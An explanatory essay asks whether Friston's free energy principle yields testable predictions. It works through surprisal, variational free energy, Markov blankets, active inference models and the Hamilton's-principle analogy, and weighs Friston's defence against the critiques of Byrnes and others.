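# Does the free energy principle make testable predictions about behaviour or goals?

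## What the free energy principle says

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle. It is a mathematical claim that anything that persists and has a boundary between itself and its surroundings can be described as if it were minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. This description would apply to a bacterium, a woodlouse and a person alike, which raises the question of whether it can be used to predict what any one of them will do or want.

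Friston's first versions of the principle, from 2006, were about the brain. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, describe the early argument as heuristic. Living things resist disorder, so they must keep the spread of states they occupy small. Free energy is an upper bound on that spread, and a nervous system could compute the bound but not the spread itself. From 2012 Friston rebuilt the argument on the physics of randomly fluctuating systems, and this version no longer requires the system to have a brain.

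Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) point out in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that the principle's free energy is a different quantity from the free energy of statistical mechanics. Both have the form of an energy minus an entropy, but the entropy here is that of a probability distribution about the outside world and has nothing directly to do with heat.

### Surprisal, generative models and free energy

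The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p(o). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A certain event has a surprisal of 0 nats, a fair coin landing heads 0.693, and a one-in-a-hundred event about 4.6. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives seeing an elephant in an office as an example of a high-surprisal observation. Surprisal measures improbability rather than a feeling, so a fish on a beach is in a high-surprisal state for a fish whether or not anything startles it.

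Organisms keep to a tiny part of the states they could be in. Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a human body, which could in principle be at 90 degrees Fahrenheit with ten heartbeats a minute, but anyone who strays too far from 98 degrees and seventy beats dies. Under assumptions that *A tale of two densities* describes as mild, surprisal averaged over time equals entropy, the spread of the distribution. So a body that stays within its usual range has low average surprisal, and vice versa.

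In this literature, these probabilities come from a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution p(o, s) over observations o and their hidden causes s. The model consists of a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each cause before any observation arrives, and a likelihood, p(o|s), which gives the probability of an observation under each cause. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, uses the example of a line on the surface of an object. The hidden cause is the line's orientation, the prior might favour horizontal and vertical orientations over oblique ones, and the likelihood covers the noise and ambiguity that arise when a three-dimensional scene is projected onto a flat retina. Gershman adds that no part of the brain need contain the model explicitly, because the claim is only that the brain computes as if it had one.

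Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each hidden cause given the observation: p(s|o) = p(o|s)p(s)/p(o). Computing the denominator, p(o), requires summing over every possible hidden cause, and *Unveiling the Aha! moment* makes the standard point that in most practical cases there are far too many.

Variational inference is a way round that sum. One picks a provisional belief q(s) from some manageable family of distributions and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The score that guides the adjustment is the variational free energy:

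F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so F is an upper bound on the surprisal. The reasoner can compute the middle expression using only q and the generative model, both of which it already has.

In a simple example, an animal in a hedge is equally likely to be a fox or a cat. A listener hears a cry that has probability 0.8 if the animal is a fox and 0.2 if it is a cat. The overall probability of the cry is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprisal is 0.693 nats. Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of 0.8 that the animal is a fox.

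| Listener's belief that it is a fox | Gap between belief and posterior (KL) | Surprisal | Free energy F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 0.65 | 0.061 | 0.693 | 0.754 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.95 | 0.094 | 0.693 | 0.787 |

If the listener ignores the cry and keeps a belief of 0.5, F is 0.916. F falls as the belief approaches 0.8, equals the surprisal at 0.8, and rises again above it. Minimising F therefore gives the same answer as Bayes' rule without computing p(o).

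F is also the sum of inaccuracy, which is how badly the belief accounts for the observation, and complexity, which is how far the belief has moved from the prior. At 0.5 the listener's belief still equals the prior, so complexity is zero and inaccuracy makes up all of F, 0.916. At 0.8 complexity rises to 0.193 but inaccuracy drops to 0.500, so F falls to 0.693.

No change of belief can push F below 0.693, because the cry has already happened. Lowering F further requires a more probable observation, and often the only way to get one is to act. Suppose a lizard's model gives probability 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Feeling cold then has a surprisal of 2.303 nats and feeling warm 0.105, so a cold lizard can lower its surprisal by crawling into the sun. Perception and action can therefore both lower F. Which action lowers it depends on the model's probabilities. If they were reversed,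 the lizard would lower its surprisal by moving into the shade.

### From random motion to inference

As described so far, free energy is a statistical tool. The free energy principle is the further claim that the physics of any bounded thing that persists already looks like free energy minimisation. The argument for this claim has five steps.

The free energy principle starts with an equation for random dynamics, dx/dt = f(x) + ω, which physicists call a Langevin equation. Here x stands for all the states of some world, both the thing of interest and everything around it. Their rate of change is the sum of a regular part, f(x), and noise, ω. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, describes f as a summary of what we know about the system's motion and ω as a summary of what we don't. Friston and his co-authors start here because much of existing physics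 does too.

The next assumption is a steady state, in which the probability distribution p(x) over the system's states no longer changes with time, though the system still moves between states. Millidge and colleagues illustrate this with two cups of coffee and cream. In a cup left alone, the cream spreads evenly and the mixture settles into equilibrium. In a cup that someone keeps stirring in one direction, the mixture is just as even, but it circulates for as long as the stirrer supplies energy. Organisms resemble the stirred cup. The argument takes the steady state as an axiom and derives what must be true of a system that has one. It does not show that a given system has a steady state, or how the system reached it.

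What must be true is that the flow has a particular form. Leaving aside a correction term, one can rewrite it as

f(x) = −Γ∇ℑ(x) + Q∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x)

Here ∇ℑ is the slope of surprisal, Γ is the strength of the noise, and Q makes the system circulate along lines of equal surprisal. The Γ term moves the system towards lower surprisal. On this reading, the system keeps moving towards its most probable states while the noise keeps pushing it away from them.

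A marble jostled at random in a bowl of syrup is a simple example. Its distance from the bottom along one line is x, and the pull back is −kx. If the noise has variance 2Γ, the marble's position settles into a bell curve with variance Γ/k. The surprisal of position x is then kx²/2Γ plus a constant, and its slope is kx/Γ. Multiplying this slope by −Γ gives −kx, the original pull. The marble descends on surprisal because the pull toward the bottom makes positions near it probable. This doesn't require the marble to prefer the bottom, and rewriting the pull in terms of surprisal adds no information about the marble's motion to the original equation.

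The fourth ingredient is a boundary, called a Markov blanket. It is a set of states that makes the inside conditionally independent of the outside: p(e, i | b) = p(e | b) p(i | b), for external states e, internal states i and blanket states b. Someone who knows the blanket states learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. The blanket has sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which the inside influences. For a bacterium, Millidge and colleagues take the cell's contents as internal, the fluid around it as external, and the membrane and flagella as the blanket. Inside and outside may still be strongly correlated, since each affects the other through the blanket. Da Costa reports that since 2021 he and others have come to define the blanket over whole trajectories instead of momentary states. Researchers dispute which real systems satisfy either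 definition.

For each state of the blanket there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Under suitable conditions one can pair the two, so that the internal state serves as a label for the distribution. If the amount of some protein inside the bacterium tends to rise and fall with the sugar outside, then an observer who measured the protein could write down a distribution over sugar levels. Researchers in this field call that distribution the bacterium's belief. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) states that it uses "belief" and "probability density" interchangeably, and that "belief" does not mean a proposition that somebody holds true.

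Given this label, the downhill flow of internal and active states becomes a descent on variational free energy. The internal part of this flow looks like perception and the active part looks like action. In this bare version, the generative model is the steady-state distribution, read as a joint distribution over what is outside and what is inside. The surprisal here is that of the thing's interior and boundary states together, whereas the hedge example concerned a single observation.

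A second difference from the hedge is that the bare principle has no gap between belief and posterior, whereas the listener's free energy fell because such a gap closed. Friston and colleagues define q as equal to the true conditional distribution, so the KL term is zero and F equals surprisal. They acknowledge that in ordinary variational inference only the divergence drives the updating, while here it contributes nothing. They ask whether talk of inference is then "teleological window-dressing", and answer that it isn't, because under somewhat different assumptions about the noise the most likely paths of such a system coincide with those of a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy data. Millidge and colleagues attribute any remaining gap to the limits of the scientist's model, not to a mistake by the system.

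The mathematics is also symmetrical. It still holds if the labels "internal" and "external" are swapped, so the pond can be described as inferring the bacterium just as the bacterium can be described as inferring the pond. Both Friston's group and Millidge and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry, which is a reason not to read too much into the word "inference".

### The principle, active inference and process theories

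Three different things go by the name of free energy, and a good deal of the argument about testability comes from sliding between them.

The free energy principle itself is the five-step argument above. It applies to anything that satisfies the conditions, with or without a nervous system. It takes the steady-state distribution as given, so it can't be used to derive where a creature will be found.

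To build an active inference model, a scientist first writes down a generative model for an agent, including a distribution over the states the agent is supposed to end up in. The scientist then computes the perceptions and actions that minimise free energy under that generative model. Millidge and colleagues describe this as a change from interpreting given dynamics to constructing agents that can achieve specific goals. Versions that plan ahead score each course of action by a related quantity, expected free energy. The results are simulations of particular creatures doing particular tasks, which scientists can compare with observed behaviour.

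A process theory is a hypothesis about how a brain or organism carries out the minimisation. The best known is predictive coding, which holds that feedback pathways in the brain carry predictions and feedforward pathways carry prediction errors, the differences between what was predicted and what arrived. Friston and his collaborators derived a form of predictive coding from free energy minimisation, but Gershman lists the assumptions they had to add. The generative model has to be hierarchical, with causes at a higher level producing causes at a lower one. The approximate belief has to split into separate parts, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The free energy has to be replaced by a quadratic approximation around its minimum, and the brain has to find that minimum by gradient descent, moving down the slope in steps. Without one of these assumptions, the result may not be predictive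 coding, and some researchers have built variants that don't use predictive coding at all. Evidence that the cortex has no error signals would therefore count against predictive coding but not against the free energy principle.

Researchers use these labels inconsistently. In an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, Friston distinguishes the principle from predictive coding, then says that he and his colleagues now tend to call the principle "active inference". Millidge and colleagues instead class active inference as a process theory, alongside predictive coding. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) also classes it as a process theory, treating the principle as a mathematical construct and active inference as the falsifiable part. When judging what evidence bears on a claim, it is safest to ignore the label and look for a specific generative model, because a claim that comes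 with one can usually be tested.

### What makes a prediction testable

A prediction is testable if some possible observation would contradict it. Most hypotheses yield testable predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which are further hypotheses about the situation, the instruments or the starting conditions. Friston and colleagues illustrate this with the principle of least action in physics. Nobody can learn how to throw a ball from the principle alone, but given the forces on a particular ball and where it starts, one can simulate its path.

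The same goes for the hypothesis that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. As Gershman notes, it doesn't specify which priors and likelihoods people have; it only requires that the posterior follow from them. In the hedge example, an experimenter might assume that listeners consider a fox and a cat equally likely before hearing the cry, and that they judge correctly how informative the cry is. Together with Bayes' rule, these assumptions predict a confidence of 0.8, but the listeners might report 0.65.

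At least one of the assumptions is false, but the result alone doesn't show which. People may not follow Bayes' rule. They may also follow it but start out believing that foxes are rarer than cats, since a prior of about 0.32 for a fox yields 0.65. Or they may have taken the cry to be weaker evidence than it was, since likelihoods of 0.65 and 0.35 yield 0.65 as well. An experimenter who can choose the prior after seeing the data can make the hypothesis fit any single number between 0 and 1.

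The rescue becomes testable if the experimenter must keep the same assumption in new cases. Suppose that on another night a different animal is in the hedge, and its cry is as typical of cats as the first was of foxes. Listeners who think foxes are rare start again from the same prior, and should put the chance that this animal is a fox at about 0.10. Those who merely discount the evidence should say 0.35. A report of 0.6 would count against both explanations. Auxiliary assumptions are harmless when someone can check them separately or apply them unchanged to a new case, but a hypothesis loses its empirical content if they are free to change with every result.

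Gershman argues that when a free energy model fails, the error may be in the idea that the brain is Bayesian, in the particular approximation, or in the particular generative model. A theory that combines all three makes it hard to tell which is wrong, so he recommends verifying the assumptions in each application. He exempts the principle itself, because data cannot refute a set of consistent mathematical statements. Friston also holds that the principle cannot be falsified. Data can show that a real system does not meet the principle's conditions, in which case the mathematics is still correct but does not apply to that system.

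The kind of claim being tested also matters. In a story reprinted by Slate Star Codex, Friston recalls watching woodlice in a garden when he was eight. They seemed to be scurrying in search of shade. After half an hour he decided that they had no such purpose, and that they accumulated in the shade because they moved more slowly there than in the sun.

A descriptive claim about the woodlice concerns only their pattern of behaviour, so it holds whatever goes on inside them. They are mostly in shade, so shade is their low-surprisal state, and one can describe their movements as tending towards low surprisal.

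A normative claim sets a standard against which an animal can be compared, such as how a woodlouse ought to move to avoid drying out, or how confident the listener at the hedge ought to be. The listener's answer of 0.65 counts against the empirical claim that people follow Bayes' rule, but it does not refute the rule as a standard. Gershman notes that departures from the rule are numerous, though approximate inference may account for some. Friston and colleagues present the free energy principle as normative in this sense, describing self-organisation as optimal Bayesian design and decision-making.

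A mechanistic claim is about the parts that produce the pattern and how they work together. Ramstead and colleagues say that dynamics describe how something behaves, mechanics explain how the behaviour comes about, and principles explain why, and they offer the free energy principle as an explanation of the last kind. By "mechanics", however, they mean equations of motion, as in classical mechanics, and someone could have a complete set of these without having identified any neurons.

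The woodlice end up in the shade through a simple mechanism, which is that they slow down in the dark. A different animal might remember where the shady spots are and walk to them. Counting the animals in the shade would not show which mechanism they used, but moving the shade would. Animals with a memory would go first to the old place, now in full sun, while animals that merely slow down in the dark would have no reason to favour it.

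## Friston's view: the principle cannot be tested, but models built on it can

Friston's descriptions of the free energy principle have ranged from a theory of the brain to a near-tautology. In 2009, in a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, he wrote that "nearly every aspect" of the brain's anatomy and physiology starts to make sense in light of the principle. In a 2010 review, he stated that any self-organising system at equilibrium with its surroundings must minimise its free energy. He also proposed the principle as a possible unified theory of the brain, but said nobody had yet established that unification. He expected little to follow from the principle if it only integrated existing theories, but hoped it would also help settle questions such as whether the brain chemical dopamine signals surprise or an error in predicted reward.

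Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, responded to the complaint that Bayesian theories of the brain don't yield testable process theories. They called the scepticism understandable and conceded that many such theories make no detailed predictions about physiology. They then derived a process theory from the premise that "everything minimizes variational free energy". They chose a standard kind of generative model and worked out how neurons would behave if their activity moved down the slope of free energy. The simulated neurons reproduced several effects seen in real ones. For example, their response to a repeated stimulus faded, and some of them behaved like place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Neuroscientists already knew about these effects, so the simulations show that the model can accommodate them, which is weaker evidence than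 a prediction that could have failed.

Friston made his plainest statement on falsifiability in a 2018 interview, *Of woodlice and men* (Friston, Fortier and Friedman). He said that the free energy principle, like Hamilton's principle in physics, "cannot be falsified", and that "there's not much you can do with it" except ask whether measurable systems conform to it. By contrast, predictive coding and the idea that the brain performs Bayesian inference are hypotheses, which evidence may or may not support. He also called the free energy principle a "normative principle that things may or may not conform to", which is hard to reconcile with the premise, from a year earlier, that everything minimises free energy. If some things don't conform, then the claim that a brain conforms is an ordinary factual claim that could be false.

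When Fortier and Friedman raised the charge that his frameworks are unfalsifiable, Friston replied that calling a framework falsifiable is a category error and that only a null hypothesis can be falsified. He said scientists should instead compare how much evidence competing hypotheses accumulate. That standard is reasonable, but the bare principle can't be assessed this way. A hypothesis accumulates evidence only if it makes some observations more probable than others, and the principle gives no probability to any particular observation until someone supplies a model.

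By 2022 Friston and colleagues were calling the principle "(almost) tautological". Many biological theories are about what things must do in order to exist, but Friston and colleagues asked what things must do, given that they exist. They called the answer a general description of things defined in a particular way, not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. But they allowed that the principle may be refutable in so far as its assumptions are about a particular kind of real system.

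The same paper also presents the principle as a normative account of self-organisation, as well as a descriptive one. On this account, a system behaves optimally by maximising marginal likelihood, which is the probability of its states under its generative model. In the bare version, that model is the system's own steady-state distribution, so behaving optimally means being in the states it usually occupies. Every system that meets the conditions does this most of the time, so nobody could use the standard to tell a well-adapted bacterium from a badly adapted one. If a scientist instead bases the model on something else, such as what an animal needs to survive, the animal can fail to meet the standard.

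### How a principle yields a prediction

Friston argues that committing to a generative model means committing to a specific, falsifiable theory. He and his colleagues compare this with how physicists use the principle of least action, also called Hamilton's principle.

Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball into the air and catches it two seconds later. The ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy at each instant is called the Lagrangian, and the Lagrangian's total over the flight is the action. According to Hamilton's principle, the ball takes the path whose action doesn't change, to a first approximation, when the path is altered slightly. In this case, that path has the least action. The table compares two-second flights that reach different heights, with gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared.

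| Peak height in metres | Action in joule-seconds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.45 | −24.0 |
| 4.90 | −32.0 |
| 7.35 | −24.0 |
| 9.80 | 0 |

The action is lowest for a peak of 4.9 metres, which anyone can check by measuring the height. If a beach ball rises only four metres, the physicist will conclude that the Lagrangian left out air resistance, and will keep the principle of least action. Friston wants to treat the free energy principle the same way. The generative model corresponds to the Lagrangian, and a failed prediction counts against the model rather than the principle.

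In the 2017 scheme, the modeller specifies how probable each observation is in each hidden state, how actions change those states, and which outcomes the agent prefers. Each course of action is then scored by its expected free energy, G, which is lower the more the course is expected to produce preferred outcomes and to yield information. The probability that the agent chooses a course is proportional to exp(−γG), where γ sets how consistently it picks courses with lower G.

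Suppose a maze has two arms. The left arm always holds food, the right arm never does, and a rat goes left on 73% of trials. With γ at 1, the model fits this behaviour if the rat's prior preferences favour food over no food by one nat. The experimenter then puts food in the left arm on a random half of visits. If the modeller keeps the same numbers and treats the food as pure noise, the advantage of going left drops to half a nat, and the model predicts that the rat will go left on 62% of trials. If rats went left on 90% of trials, that would be strong evidence against the model.

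The modeller could instead treat the presence of food as a hidden fact that the rat discovers by looking. Going left then also brings 0.693 nats of information, and the prediction rises from 62% to 77%. Both versions are active inference models of the same maze. Each can be falsified if the modeller chooses it before seeing what the rats do, but a modeller who chooses afterwards can fit either result.

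In the 2018 interview, Friston named a prediction by Stewart Shipp as one of his favourites among those still awaiting confirmation. In predictive coding, errors travel up the cortical hierarchy and predictions travel down it, so Shipp expects that no principal cell in the cortex has a branching axon that carries its messages both up and down. Finding such cells would be evidence against this version of predictive coding. Friston also named process theories that he thinks have already fared badly, including the proposal that neurons represent beliefs by sampling from the posterior.

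In a comment below an interview with Friston in The Brains Blog's *AI and Agency* series, Wolfgang Stegemann called the separation of principle from process theory a deflection that shields the theory from scrutiny. That charge is too strong if the complaint is only that a failed model doesn't refute the principle, because the same is true of Hamilton's principle in the beach ball example. It has more force when people count successful models as evidence for the principle, since it is inconsistent to do that without also counting failed models against it. If the rats go left 62% of the time, that supports the first model over the second, but it isn't evidence for the free energy principle, which is equally compatible with 77%.

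### What plays the part of the Lagrangian

Apart from the ball's height and speed, its Lagrangian contains only its mass and the strength of gravity. A physicist can weigh the ball before throwing it and measure gravity with a pendulum. The same formula, with the same value for gravity, then works for a stone.

The free energy principle has an action of its own. Friston and colleagues define the action of a path as the negative logarithm of its probability, given where the system starts. For the marble in the bowl of syrup, whose pull towards the bottom is −kx and whose noise has variance 2Γ, the corresponding Lagrangian is

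L = (dx/dt + kx)² / 4Γ − k/2

The first term can't be negative, and it is zero when dx/dt = −kx. So the path of least action is the one on which the marble slides towards the bottom without any jostling. Friston and colleagues say more generally that the path of least action is the flow without random fluctuations. But we have to know this flow to write down the Lagrangian L, so minimising the action only recovers what we already knew about how the marble moves.

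Physicists do the same for a single ball in the air, since the slope of the ball's potential energy gives the force on it. But their method saves work when the ball hangs from a string. The same expression for kinetic minus potential energy, together with the fixed length of the string, gives the swing of the pendulum without the physicist having to work out how hard the string pulls. The marble's Lagrangian can't be reused in this way. To write one for a woodlouse, a biologist would first need the woodlouse's own law of motion.

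Friston proposes the generative model for the Lagrangian's role, and it is a better candidate. But it is harder to determine independently than a mass. In a laboratory task the experimenter knows the real odds, but the model has to contain the odds the animal acts on, which may not match the real ones. Friston and colleagues stress that a generative model can differ greatly in form from the process that produces the sensations. Preferences are even harder to determine, because a modeller usually has to infer them from the behaviour the model is supposed to explain.

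In 2017, Friston and colleagues listed tasks to which researchers had applied earlier versions of their scheme, including trust games, drawing beads from an urn, and a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley. They thought the scheme would in principle apply to any choice behaviour. The list is good evidence that the same form of model can be used for different tasks. For the analogy with the ball to hold, some of the numbers would also have to stay the same across tasks. For example, a modeller would estimate a person's preferences and γ from the urn task, then use those values to predict what that person does in another game with the same rewards.

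### Simplicity and fruitfulness

Friston told StarTalk that the free energy principle is a method because it is a principle "in the spirit of physics". A method can be better or worse than other methods, but it can't be true or false. One of the neuroscientists Slate Star Codex consulted similarly saw the principle more as an elegant way of looking at things than as a scientific theory.

Beren Millidge, the lead author of the 2021 walkthrough of the mathematics, has proposed ways of judging this. He illustrates the need for them with an invented "principle of prime action", on which everything moves so that its action is a prime number. This principle is also unfalsifiable, because adding a suitable constant to the Lagrangian makes the action of any motion prime without changing the predicted motion. The thrown ball has an action of −32.0, for example, and adding a constant of about 19.5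 raises the action over two seconds to 7. An unfalsifiable principle can therefore be nonsense, even though Hamilton's principle is unfalsifiable too.

Millidge's first criterion is simplicity. The Lagrangians that physicists use are short and tidy, and he suspects that the ones prime action requires would not be. He proposes measuring simplicity with the Solomonoff prior, which gives less weight to hypotheses that take a longer computer program to state. A principle with a very low weight would then be effectively refuted whenever a rival could explain the same data. No algorithm can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, so in practice this criterion is more a guide to judgement than a test.

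A rough count shows why rewriting the flow f in terms of surprisal may not simplify it. For a system with ten variables, f consists of ten functions. The rewritten version needs one function for the surprisal, plus the array Q that makes the system circulate, which can have up to 45 independent entries. If nothing circulates, as in the coffee left alone in its cup, Q is zero and one function replaces ten. Living things are more like the stirred cup, and for them the rewritten law is shorter only if Q is simple.

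Millidge's second criterion is fruitfulness. The principle of least action unified classical mechanics, already a successful science, and physicists later extended it to quantum theory. Millidge doesn't see which existing field the free energy principle has unified in this way. He credits it with inspiring active inference, and says it would be a significant win if brains turned out to work like that. He thinks it's probably too early to tell whether the principle is fruitful.

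Friston and colleagues claim that expected free energy unifies two existing approaches. Without its information-gain term, it reduces to the expected utility of economics, and without its preference term, it reduces to a standard rule for designing informative experiments. This alone is not much of an achievement, since any sum of two quantities contains each of them as a special case. But the sum also fixes the relative weight of the two terms, which a theory that merely listed both motives would leave open. A nat of information counts exactly as much as a nat of preference, and the prediction of 77% for the rats depended on this. The restriction comes from the planning versions of active inference, where experimenters can test it.

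### Laws of motion without a Lagrangian

Millidge grants Friston that nobody could completely falsify the principle of least action, because he presumes, without checking, that one could find some Lagrangian for any law of motion. But many pairs of second-order equations have no Lagrangian. Mathematicians call the search for one the inverse problem of the calculus of variations. Hermann von Helmholtz published conditions for a solution in 1887, and in 1941 Jesse Douglas worked out which pairs of second-order equations have one.

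With a single coordinate, Millidge is right. Even a ball falling through air that resists in proportion to its speed has a Lagrangian, although it is an odd one that grows exponentially with time. With two coordinates he is wrong in general. Take a particle whose accelerations are

d²x/dt² = y² and d²y/dt² = x

These equations follow from the Lagrangian (dx/dt)(dy/dt) + y³/3 + x²/2. Now change the first equation to d²x/dt² = x² + y². For this pair, the Helmholtz conditions call for three quantities a, b and c that play the part of masses, stay constant along every motion, and satisfy

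2y·a − 2x·b − c = 0

Since a, b and c are constant along the motion, differentiating this equation with respect to time gives (dy/dt)·a = (dx/dt)·b. Differentiating again and substituting the accelerations gives x·a = (x² + y²)·b. Position and velocity can take any values, and in general both equations hold only if a and b are zero, which makes c zero too. A Lagrangian with no masses yields no equations for the accelerations, so no Lagrangian works for this law of motion.

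There is a way out, which is to add an imaginary variable for each real one. With two extra variables u and v, the expression

−(du/dt)(dx/dt) − (dv/dt)(dy/dt) − u(x² + y²) − vx

is a Lagrangian that gives the right accelerations for x and y. The same trick works for any law of motion, but u and v correspond to nothing that anyone has observed in the particle.

Hamilton's principle therefore has a strict form and a permissive one. In the strict form, a physicist claims that particular measured quantities obey a Lagrangian, with no invented extra variables, and some possible motions would prove the claim wrong. Much of physics passes this test, which is a discovery about the world. The permissive form allows unlimited extra variables, so it excludes nothing and, as with prime action, no observation could contradict it. Friston's remark that Hamilton's principle cannot be falsified is true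 only of the permissive form, but the principle's reputation rests on the strict form.

The action that Friston and colleagues define also excludes nothing by itself, because one can write it down for any flow f. The free energy principle excludes systems only by further requiring a steady state and a Markov blanket. For example, a speck that drifts at constant speed along an endless line while noise jostles it has such an action, but it never settles into a steady state, so the principle doesn't apply to it. Like Helmholtz's conditions for Lagrangians, these are conditions that a given set of equations can fail. To test whether the principle describes a bacterium, one would first have to check these conditions by measuring how the bacterium moves and changes.

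## The critics' view: a tautology that explains nothing about minds

Most critics agree with Friston that nobody can refute the free energy principle, but they dispute whether that leaves it worth having. Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and now works on the brain and AI safety, concluded in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that he need never think about it.

He accepts some of the ideas that go under the principle's name. He believes that the cortex and thalamus together have a generative model that predicts incoming sensations and changes when the predictions fail, and that they interpret sensations in a way loosely like Bayesian inference. He considers these hypotheses substantive because they might be false. But he objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate.

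### What follows from the principle follows without it

A proof shows that a theorem was already implicit in its premises. In that sense, Byrnes says, even Fermat's Last Theorem is a fancy way of writing 0 = 0. Likewise, anyone who derives a result from the free energy principle could derive it from the principle's premises, which he summarises as "a thing with homeostasis and bodily integrity". Homeostasis is the ability to keep internal conditions, such as temperature, within limits.

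This gives Byrnes a quick way to check any claim that the principle implies organisms do a particular thing. If the claim were right, every possible self-maintaining system would have to do that thing, so one imaginary exception would refute the claim.

He applies the check to the statement that an agent learns an internal model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. A simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment would have no use for learning about its surroundings and would not evolve the machinery to do so. But it would still maintain itself, so the principle would still apply to it.

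A defender could reply that "learning" here means only that a thing's inside carries information about its outside, as a rock's temperature does about the air. But the imaginary organism doesn't learn even in this weak sense, because its internal states can't vary with surroundings that never change. A better defence would limit the claim to organisms whose surroundings change. Refuting that narrower claim would take a different counterexample, such as an organism that survives heat and cold because it has a thick shell, without keeping track of the temperature.

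One weakness in the argument is that "homeostasis and bodily integrity" only loosely summarises the premises. The formal argument requires a steady state and a Markov blanket, so a critic's toy system must have both to refute it. The organism in the uniform environment meets the Markov blanket condition, since a constant outside is statistically independent of everything. Roman Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, adds that a newer version of the principle describes whole paths and doesn't require a steady state, so judging the principle on work from before 2022 may be unfair. The new premises may change which counterexamples count, but the newer version is also a deduction from premises, so counterexamples can test it too.

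Byrnes thinks some tautologies are useful. Physicists need Noether's theorem, for example, which links every continuous symmetry in the laws of physics to a quantity that stays constant. The laws treat all directions alike, so a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps the same angular momentum. A physicist could prove this without mentioning Noether's theorem, but the proof would look much like a proof of the theorem itself. The fact that 111,111,111 squared is 12,345,678,987,654,321 is just as certain but less useful, because nobody comes across it while working on something else.

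Byrnes considers the free energy principle trivia. He says he has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that wasn't easier to discuss without it. People can understand that the cortex learns from prediction errors without knowing the principle, and that idea is much older than the principle. He acknowledges that he is describing his own experience, but a defender could answer him with a single good example.

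Leventov's example is the DishBrain experiment, in which Brett Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong and reported that the neurons learned to play. He thinks this result would be hard to make sense of without active inference. When a reader questioned whether the neurons had learned anything, Leventov replied that he wasn't offering the experiment as evidence, and that the free energy principle needs no evidence because it is a mathematical tool. Even if he is right about the neurons, the example shows that active inference is useful, and Byrnes was asking about the free energy principle.

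Leventov also points out that *On Bayesian Mechanics* compares the free energy principle with Noether's theorem, so both sides agree on what kind of statement it is. But a physicist can use Noether's theorem to infer one fact from another. If nothing in the molecule's surroundings favours any direction, she can infer that its angular momentum stays constant, and each of these facts can be checked separately. With the bare free energy principle, a scientist only relabels the steady-state distribution as a generative model.

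### Bacteria, people and burning stars

Byrnes thinks the free energy principle is a poor place to start if you want to understand people, because it is equally true of bacteria. He wants to know how curiosity works, what causes borderline personality disorder, and what one brain region, the retrosplenial cortex, is signalling to another, the superior colliculus. He doesn't expect the answers to have much in common with anything in bacteria.

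One could object that the laws of physics are also true of both, and that this isn't considered a flaw in physics. Byrnes answers that the laws of physics, given a system's starting conditions, completely constrain what it does, while self-maintenance constrains it very little. A self-maintaining thing may explore its surroundings or ignore them, and may turn on the light in a dark room or leave it off.

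He makes the same point with Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of classical mechanics. It applies to stars, but it would be nonsense to say that stars burn hydrogen because of it, since it would still apply if they burned something else or nothing at all. He objects in the same way to claims that brains learn models because of the free energy principle.

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a neuroscientist thinks there is a 30% chance that the signals to the superior colliculus help to turn the eyes towards remembered places. The free energy principle holds whether or not they do, so taking it into account leaves the probability at 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 30%.

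Other critics have complained that the principle is too general. In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, Gomez-Marin warned that by trying to understand everything in principle "we may explain nothing in practice". *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* names generality as the core criticism of the free energy principle, and contrasts the principle with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness with a reputation for being too precise.

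Leventov replies that a general framework is valuable mainly for its generality, which gives people a common vocabulary for classifying more specific theories, including theories of brain function. He thinks this matters especially for AI safety, because we don't know what design the first human-level systems will have. This is a reasonable case for using the principle as a vocabulary, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the principle explains nothing about minds, because a vocabulary can classify theories equally well whether they are right or wrong.

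Leventov also makes a concession that helps Byrnes. He thinks the bare principle deals only with beliefs about the present, and that active inference adds the goals and choices. He says that much of the literature "papers over" this step, and he prefers to treat active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. If he is right, even a very successful active inference model of human curiosity wouldn't show that the free energy principle was the right place to start. He considers active inference in its current form "doomed" as a general theory of agency, because most thinking systems can't combine all their beliefs into one coherent probability distribution. He still expects it to remain useful, as Newton's mechanics has.

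### The thermostat quiz

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room falls below a set temperature. In active inference terms, the thermostat "predicts" that the room will stay at that temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes accepts that someone can work out this description in detail, but he doubts that it helps anyone think. He asks what would happen if the switch became sticky, if an AND gate or an OR gate connected two thermostats to the heater, or if the heater could start only once an hour. He bets that people will find these questions easy if they think in terms of feedback, but not if they think in terms of prediction.

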